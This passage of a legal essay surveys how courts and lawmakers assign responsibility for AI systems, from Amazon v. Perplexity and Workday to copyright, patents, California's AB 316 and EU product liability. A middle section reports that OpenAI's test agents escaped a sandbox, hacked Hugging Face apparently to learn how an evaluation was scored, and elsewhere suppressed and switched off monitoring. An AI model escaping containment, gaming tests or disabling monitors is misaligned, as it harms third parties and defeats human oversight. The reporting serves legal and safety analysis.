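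Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional Assistant, an AI agent that carries out tasks on websites. In an example from Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a user tells it to buy toilet paper on Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages, while the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page.

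Amazon tried to block the Assistant and sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. Techdirt reports that Perplexity got round the block by leaving out the text that would have identified its software. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its servers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

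On 9 March the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. She found the access unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, regardless of what its customers had allowed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

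On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. The court first found that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, had contacted Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to gain access, and decided that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access with the Assistant's help.

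The Assistant itself could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to "whoever" gains access, a word that covers individuals and companies. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

This conclusion ruled out the Assistant but left open who was using it. Perplexity and the customer might both have been using it, since Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for each page. The judges rejected this possibility largely because of where the browser ran. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own machines, those machines would have contacted Amazon directly, and the result might have been different even if the customer's request and the Assistant's choices had been the same. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies offering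 AI agents avoid such direct connections.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, a principle unrelated to AI under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applied because the same law creates both civil claims and crimes. If Perplexity were an intruder, its customers might be criminals for helping it. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct.

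The court's treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes access, and a server that sends an agent instructions about which button to press arguably helps to cause the access that follows. The court nevertheless held that the two claims must succeed or fail together.

Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, compares the ruling with two earlier disputes. In one, a cable company kept recordings of television programmes on its own equipment, but a court held that the customers who pressed the button had made the copies. In the other, Ticketmaster won its case against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers and relayed their purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A supplier can apparently do so much for its customers that it becomes the one acting, but Goldman finds no clear line where this happens.

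He also asks how the ruling affects customers. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends an agent to the site might be breaking a contract. A customer who only wanted to buy toilet paper may not know about the blocks or how Perplexity avoided them. Calling the Assistant a tool moved responsibility towards the party who knew least about how it worked.

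The August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its two hacking claims, and it sent the rest of the dispute back to the trial court. The judges said they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep the Assistant off its site.

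### Software that turns applicants away

Perplexity benefited because the customer was the one using the tool. Workday, which sells employers software for screening job applicants, tried a similar argument with less success. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

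Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers did the hiring. But US discrimination law also applies to anyone authorised to act as an employer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. On his account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

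The legal agent in this theory is Workday, not its software. But what the software does helps determine whether Workday has that role, and the claim against Workday is stronger the less the software resembles a simple tool. An employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet by years of experience has made the decision and used the spreadsheet to carry it out. If Workday's system decides which qualities matter, the employer has given away part of the decision, and Workday is the obvious company to answer for it.

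Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

### What the programmer knew

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, so they are hard to apply when two programs have made a deal. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

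Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market was too thin to give a reliable price. The usual rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the program sold ether at roughly 250 times the market price. The buyers were customers whose trades Quoine's software was closing out, and no person on either side knew what was happening.

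Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract if one side was badly mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. Since a program has no knowledge in the relevant sense, the court had to identify a person whose knowledge would count.

The majority considered what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It did so because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and they did what their programmers had set them to do. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin as a precaution and had not believed that anyone would accept it by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

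A trading agent built on a language model would not fit this reasoning. Such models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can lead to different prices. B2C2's programmer had picked the number 10 and could explain why to a court. Even if a company switched off the randomness, a price the model arrived at would involve no programmer's thoughts that a court could examine, and the people who trained the model may never have heard of the trading firm.

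If courts kept asking only what the programmer knew, the answer would nearly always be "nothing", and a firm could keep whatever its agent gained from another party's obvious mistake. A court could instead look at what the firm knew when it gave the agent its instructions and spending limits. Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach extends more easily to language models, because a court can judge the price without finding out where it came from.

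### Chatbots as products

Courts can avoid asking what the maker knew by treating the software as a product. The maker can then be liable for a defective design even if nobody at the company expected a particular output.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. Garcia sued the company behind it, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was not a product, because product liability traditionally covers physical goods and not the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

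Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, based on the allegation that Google had helped build its technology into the app. That theory could matter when one company's model goes into another company's product. It matters less when a lab uses its own older models to build a new one, since the lab made the components too. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the app was defective.

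Florida has since taken up the same idea. In June 2026 it became the first US state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes a complaint that treats ChatGPT as both a product subject to liability and a public nuisance. California used the public nuisance doctrine against OpenAI five months later.

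The distinction between design and ideas may be hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is clearly a design fault. A tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user says comes from training, so it is part of the design, but it affects the user only through the chatbot's words.

### Asking a chatbot about a lawsuit

Two American rulings from February 2026 concerned people who had used chatbots to prepare their own cases. In both, the court had to decide whether the other side could see the results.

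In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the defendants sought records of the ChatGPT use of a woman who was suing them without a lawyer. US courts protect "work product", the material that a party prepares for litigation, but a party can lose this protection by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. The judge found that Warner had not lost it, because programs like ChatGPT are "tools, not persons", and typing her thoughts into one was not like showing them to the other side.

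Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work out a possible defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to keep what users typed and to pass it to others, including the government, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. The documents were not protected as work product either, because they were not made at his lawyers' request and did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

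The rulings seem to disagree about whether a chatbot's user is talking to anyone. The court in *Warner* gave little weight to the company behind the software, but in *Heppner* the company's involvement was one reason the defendant lost. Much of this difference comes from the rules on disclosure. Telling a stranger a secret usually ends attorney-client privilege, but it ends work-product protection only if the secret is likely to reach an opponent.

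Rakoff added that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Claude might then have functioned like a trained professional working as a lawyer's agent, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. The same program producing the same text could have a different legal role depending on who asked for the work.

### How much the label decides

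The label "tool" is not enough to predict the results of these cases. It helped Warner as a user of software and Perplexity as a supplier, possibly at the expense of Perplexity's customers. Air Canada was liable because its chatbot was part of its website. Workday may be liable because its software allegedly does more than carry out an employer's instructions.

The rulings are easier to explain by what each rule requires. Hacking law requires a person who gained access, discrimination law requires an employer or its legal agent, and product liability requires a maker. In each case the judge looked for a person or company that fitted the description. Even the phrase "a tool, not a person" applied only "for statutory purposes". It established whom Amazon could sue under one law, and would have been equally true of a far more independent agent.

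The facts about a system still matter. The majority in *Quoine* relied on determinism, and Lin relied on the decisions that Workday's software allegedly makes. The Ninth Circuit observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026). A judge might find it harder to say that the user had visited Amazon if the agent had decided by itself to shop there. In authorship and inventorship cases, courts have to examine the human contribution directly, because the law requires a human author or inventor.

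The evidence for any pattern is also limited. Most of these rulings came early in a case, and they span three countries and several unrelated areas of law. McCarthy reports that the Ninth Circuit noted little to no case law on how to "ascribe responsibility for AI agents". None of these cases arose from building and testing a new model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's case against OpenAI concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a testing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out. According to the complaint, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously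 unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. It concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal an answer key. On either account, the agents had found their own way to do better on a test that people had set.

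In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick objects to the idea that the agents went rogue. In his view, they did what people had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. But OpenAI had built a sandbox to exclude some means, and the agents broke through it. His description better fits similar incidents at Anthropic, where some agents acted on false information that people had given them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had also got into outside systems. Some of their instructions had said that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had left real systems within reach.

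The hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity seems an unlikely basis for charges against OpenAI, because it requires intent and nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face's servers. Techdirt contrasts this with Robert Morris, who was convicted after he released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. A court could more easily find that OpenAI had gained access through its agents than that Perplexity had, because OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, with no customer in between.

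### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the problem of intent by using other laws. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta had announced an investigation in September, and fifteen states had joined in demanding more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania attorney general's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

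One claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, it did so partly by assuring the public that it had strong safeguards while ignoring its own policies. The company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. A court could decide whether those assurances were misleading without deciding whether an AI agent is a tool.

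The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. Bonta says OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments. This claim looks harder to prove. The known damage fell mainly on one outside company, so California has to rely on the danger to everyone else. OpenAI can reply that it has added safeguards since July.

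The suit's central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI removes protections from its models during training and experiments, though it includes them in the versions it releases, and that the company overlooked clear signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the sandbox. If California can prove this last point, it will have strong evidence of foreseeability, because a company that has seen its agents escape can expect them to escape again, even if it can't tell where they will go.

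The complaint also describes the models in terms that don't fit an ordinary tool, stating that they "do not behave predictably" and can be deceptive and adversarial (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Yet Bonta denied that this moves responsibility away from the company, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

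These positions are consistent, for the reason Köhler gave about armed robots. If OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and good at hacking, it had more reason to contain them. The agents were poor tools by the three tests. People had set the purpose, but did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face and could not refuse a result that had already reached someone else's servers. California treats those failures as reasons to hold OpenAI liable.

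OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI had acknowledged in its 26 August report that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It had also promised more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

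The reference to other labs could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It could also hurt OpenAI, which could have prepared for a danger that every lab has identified. OpenAI's public reply did not blame the agents. California's AB 316 restricts that defence.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each user misled by a false assurance, a million such users would bring the total to $5 billion. The state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

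The request for an order to stop the alleged practices is the one most likely to affect how OpenAI builds models. No court had ruled on it as of early December. A judge who granted the order would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring for such agents. Boone notes that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

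## Whether AI-written code and inventions have a human author

A company generally can't get a copyright or a patent unless a person wrote the code or invented the method. But a court can hold the company liable for harm without deciding how much of the work a machine did.

### A picture without an author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture.

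The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but Judge Millett explained that many of its provisions make sense only for people. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or child can inherit some of the rights, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that authors use.

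Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors, since an employer counts as the author of what its staff create. Millett answered that this rule transfers to the employer the rights in work that a human first created. Under this rule, an AI lab can therefore own code that its engineers wrote, but not code that only Claude wrote.

The court also cited a commission on copyright and computers, which reported in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, was "an inert instrument" that did only what people directed it to do. Lovelace said much the same of the Analytical Engine. The description fits a coding agent poorly, but the ruling doesn't depend on it still being true, because the court used it as evidence of what "author" meant when Congress passed the Act in 1976.

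Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether AI output can be copyrighted without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). On 2 March 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not make it a Supreme Court precedent.

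Most people who use AI claim to be the author themselves. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised the argument too late for the court to consider it.

### How much a person has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest official answer. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not make someone the author of what an AI system produces, because a prompt conveys an idea and copyright covers only the way someone expresses an idea.

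To illustrate this, staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. They got one, but Gemini had picked the breed and pose and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When they entered the same prompt again, they got a very different picture.

Many of the people who wrote to the US Copyright Office disagreed about whether repeated prompting makes someone an author. A group of Christian publishers compared it to a painter dabbing at a canvas until the picture is right, while the Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office sided with the Guild. A painter decides where each dab goes, while someone revising a prompt can only accept or reject what the system makes of it. The effort involved is irrelevant because US copyright depends on originality.

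The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a user who gives enough detail for the output to reflect their own conception should count as its author. This argument is more persuasive for a ten-page specification than for a one-sentence prompt. The US Copyright Office accepted that better tools might give users enough control to count as authors, but added that more automation could reduce that control. Coding agents mostly fit the second possibility, since they choose their own steps and write prompts for other agents.

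A court in Colorado is considering whether Jason Allen can claim copyright in a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. The picture won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and Allen says he revised his prompts at least 624 times. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated and refused registration when he would not, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

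A person can still own part of a work made with AI. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face surrounded by roses and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered only the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the result. It has also registered a comic book for its text and for the way its author selected and arranged AI-generated images. Someone who edits AI output creatively can also own the changes.

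### Code from a one-line request

Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the export button isn't working, and the agent writes 200 lines of code that fix it. The engineer described the fault but didn't specify any of the code. Under the US Copyright Office's approach, copyright probably doesn't cover those lines. The Office cites an older case about commissioned software, in which a court held that whoever supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than whoever supplies the disk. The programmer could be the author in that case, but the agent's code has no human author.

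Yet on this job the agent passes all three tests for being a tool. Copyright instead requires human control over how the code expresses the solution, and the Office states that the degree of control matters, not whether the result was predictable. A person can therefore be responsible for a tool's output without having authored it.

Reviewing the fix wouldn't change this, because approving code is like picking the best of several pictures. If the engineer rewrote half of the fix, she, and so the company, might get copyright in that half. If the agent had edited an older file, any lines a person wrote would keep their protection. The company could also own copyright in how its staff selected and arranged the parts of a larger program.

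This matters more as agents write more of the code. Anthropic attributes over 80% of its newly merged lines to Claude. If it sued a rival for copying its code, the rival could quote that figure in court, and Anthropic would then have to show which lines people had written. It would face a similar problem before suing, since US authors generally have to register a work first and disclose any AI-generated material in it that is more than trivial.

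The loss of copyright matters less than it seems, because copyright in software has always been narrow. It doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, so a rival may write its own program that does the same thing, whether a person or an AI wrote the original.

### Other countries

In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompting than the US does. A man had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the result. The court held that the image reflected his own intellectual achievement and that he was its author. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and it also started from the premise that an author must be human. The one-line request about the button would support only a weak claim to authorship in Beijing too.

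British law goes further by protecting computer-generated works that have no human author. A 1988 statute gives them 50 years of protection and treats as their author whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Parliament wrote this long before generative AI, and in 2022 the UK's Intellectual Property Office noted that no court had applied it to AI. But a lab that trained the model, ran it and gave it the task would have a good argument that it is the author. The same 200 lines of code might therefore have a copyright owner in the UK but not in the US. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that covers this provision, among others.

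India has a similar rule, under which the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes its creation. Thaler applied there to register the same picture, naming an AI system called DABUS as the author. On 31 August 2026 the Registrar of Copyrights decided that DABUS could not be an author but that Thaler had caused the work's creation, according to Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India*. The application still failed because Thaler had continued to name DABUS as the author.

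Patel (2026) points out in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users* that the decision helps people who control the inputs and the creative process more than those who only prompt, select or edit. An AI lab is closer to Thaler than to an ordinary customer, since it both builds and uses the system.

### What counts as inventing something

ThePrint reports that Thaler has also tried to get patents that name DABUS as the inventor, in countries including the US, the UK and New Zealand. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court that hears patent cases held that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual".

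The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023, in a case about a food container and a flashing light. It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to patents on what it devised. The judges noted that Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool, and that the result might well have been different if he had.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has since adopted the view that AI is a tool. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors", compares them to laboratory equipment, and says they remain tools even when they generate ideas.

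This guidance replaced a February 2024 version that borrowed a test for joint inventors called the *Pannu* factors. Under that test, as Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains, a person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution had to matter relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what was already well known. The USPTO now uses these factors only to decide joint inventorship among people. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so when one person works with AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

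Conception means forming "a definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research or experiment. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

The new guidance may be stricter for someone working alone with AI, although it sounds friendlier to people who use AI. A researcher who devised one important part of a method and left the rest to an agent might have met the old test by making a significant contribution. The new test requires the researcher to have conceived the whole invention. Few examiners are likely to check who conceived it, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

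### A training method devised by an agent

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a model's training more stable. The agent invents a new way of weighting the training examples, tests it on small models and writes a report. The researcher reads the report, understands the method and wants to patent it.

When the agent started work, the researcher had only a goal. Whether understanding the report afterwards counts as conception is a difficult question. Arguably it does, because a test in the guidance is whether the person knew every feature of the claimed invention, and this researcher now does. The guidance also cites old cases that let inventors use other people's ideas.

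But conception means forming the idea. A researcher who learned the complete method from a colleague would not become its inventor by understanding it, because the colleague would be the inventor. If an agent takes the colleague's place, the colleague's claim disappears, but the researcher's is no stronger. On this reading, which seems the better one, the method has no inventor and any patent on it would probably be invalid. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises companies to make sure at least one person conceived each feature the patent claims.

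The result would change if the researcher had thought of the weighting and the agent had only run the tests. Much real work falls between these cases, and the evidence of who contributed what would be in the agent's logs, which a rival challenging the patent could ask a court for. Many training methods are also hard to patent, whoever devises them, because US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical ones.

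### Protection that needs no author

A lab can avoid these problems by keeping the code and the method secret. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The law doesn't require an author or inventor, so it can cover an agent's work as easily as an engineer's. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Secrecy suits training code because customers never need to see it.

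A trade secret is weaker than a patent in that it protects a company against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival that discovers the same method independently. Independent discovery becomes more likely when several labs give similar agents the same problem. Companies that rely on secrecy also have a reason to tell outsiders less, as when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers.

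Companies that publish AI-generated work can't rely on secrecy to protect it, but they may be able to use trademark law, which protects the signs that identify a seller's goods. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character made with seven prompts. A company called Mementum is claiming a trademark in the character. Its lawyer told NPR that this avoids the question of whether an AI-generated character can be copyrighted. The other side's lawyer said Mementum knew it would lose on copyright.

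### Owning the work and disowning the harm

Ownership rules give a company a reason to emphasise what its staff contributed, but if the same work hurts someone, the company may prefer to emphasise how independently the agent acted.

Suppose a former employee copies the filter that missed doses in tablets, and the company sues for infringement, telling the court that its engineer had determined how the filter checked each dose. The injured child's parents then sue the company, which says that the agent decided to check only milligrams. The parents' lawyer could produce the earlier statement as evidence that the engineer knew what the filter left out. If the company had won the first case with that statement, a US court might not let it argue the opposite in the second, under a doctrine called judicial estoppel.

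Thaler's cases show that courts and officials hold applicants to their own account of who did the work. He told the Copyright Office that the machine had worked autonomously, and could not later rely on having directed it. In India he lost even though the registrar thought he had caused the work to be created. But these disputes were about ownership, not compensation for harm, so they didn't test the conflict. The Air Canada and Workday rulings didn't test it either, because they concerned only liability.

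The two positions can also be consistent. If the engineer wrote most of the filter but left the rule about doses to the agent, the company could own the engineer's part and truthfully say that the agent chose the rule. Even an engineer with full control over the code might not foresee all of its consequences, since programmers also write bugs when they work without agents.

A company also may gain less than it expects by blaming the agent. If it says the agent wrote the filter alone, it probably gives up the US copyright, but the parents can still sue. They would need to show that the company was careless or that its product was defective, and neither claim requires a human author.

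## How legislators and regulators assign responsibility

Legislators can write new rules for AI, whereas courts have to apply rules that mostly predate it. Some of the new rules make people liable for harm no matter how independently an AI system acted. Other rules, including AI companies' own policies, impose duties only when AI can act without people or starts to speed up AI research.

### A defence that California ruled out

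Since 1 January 2026, a California law usually called AB 316, after the bill that created it, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The full text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

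The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) originally covered only defendants who developed or used AI. Legislators later added those who modified it, so the bill also covers a company that tunes another company's model.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still make other arguments. In the case of the wrong dose, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that its chatbot had recommended two tablets on its own. But the parents would still have to prove their case, and the company could argue that no careful developer would have foreseen the mistake, that something else caused the injury, or that another person or company was partly at fault.

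The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read California's AB 316 as banning any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill barred only the claim that AI had caused the harm on its own. The Senate still amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, and the Assembly accepted the changes 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

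The amendment still allows some arguments about autonomy. A lawyer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that nobody could have known it would act as it did, and may use the same logs to show this. The court must then ask what the company knew and what precautions it took. If Köhler is right that it can be reckless to send out a machine whose behaviour is impossible to predict, this argument will hurt many of the defendants who make it.

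The law bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, an argument that had never succeeded as far as the committee knew. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the law, conceded that it would not make anyone's case easier to prove. The law's main value may be in settling the question before companies spend years litigating it.

AB 316 is less clear about AI that only helped to build the product. The text bars a defendant from blaming the AI that is "alleged to have caused" the harm. If the parents' complaint mentioned only the chatbot, the company might blame the coding agent that wrote the faulty filter and argue that the ban doesn't cover that agent. The parents could prevent this by naming both systems. The argument would be weak even if they didn't, because the company chose to use the filter.

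### Laws against AI personhood

AB 316 lets defendants point to the fault of "any other person or entity". If an AI system could be a legal person, that exception would be a serious gap, because the company could ask the court to assign most of the fault to its own software.

Several other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

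These laws address the objection to the European Parliament's "electronic persons" that a company could pass its liability to a robot with no money. A company can still get similar protection by running its AI through a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes make the parent company pay. The laws also don't specify which person should be liable instead, which requires a liability rule such as the EU's.

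### Defective software in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains that the new definition of a product includes software, even when it is built into something else. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

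According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A chatbot that goes on sale in November 2026 stays under the old rules, at least until its maker changes it substantially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts judge this by considering the product's foreseeable use and misuse, among other circumstances. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, added the effect of "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final version keeps this and also covers new features that a product acquires. If Matthias's self-adjusting lift injured a passenger in the EU, the court would consider its ability to change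 when deciding whether it was defective.

The parents of the injured child would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that the child was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. They would struggle to prove the defect and its link to the harm, because only the company knows about the filter that skipped doses in tablets. The directive helps them by allowing a court to order the company to disclose evidence if their claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. It must also presume a defect if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

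If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the parents need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works. The company can then try to prove the opposite. Much of the burden of understanding an AI-built model therefore falls on the company that built it, which gives the company a strong reason to keep records of what each agent did.

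The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may choose to exclude this defence. It wouldn't help with the wrong dose, because a single question about a child would have revealed the problem. It might help a developer whose model had picked up a hidden trait through subliminal learning, if no test known at the time would have revealed the trait. The defence depends on what the field knew, so a developer wouldn't be excused for not having read about subliminal learning.

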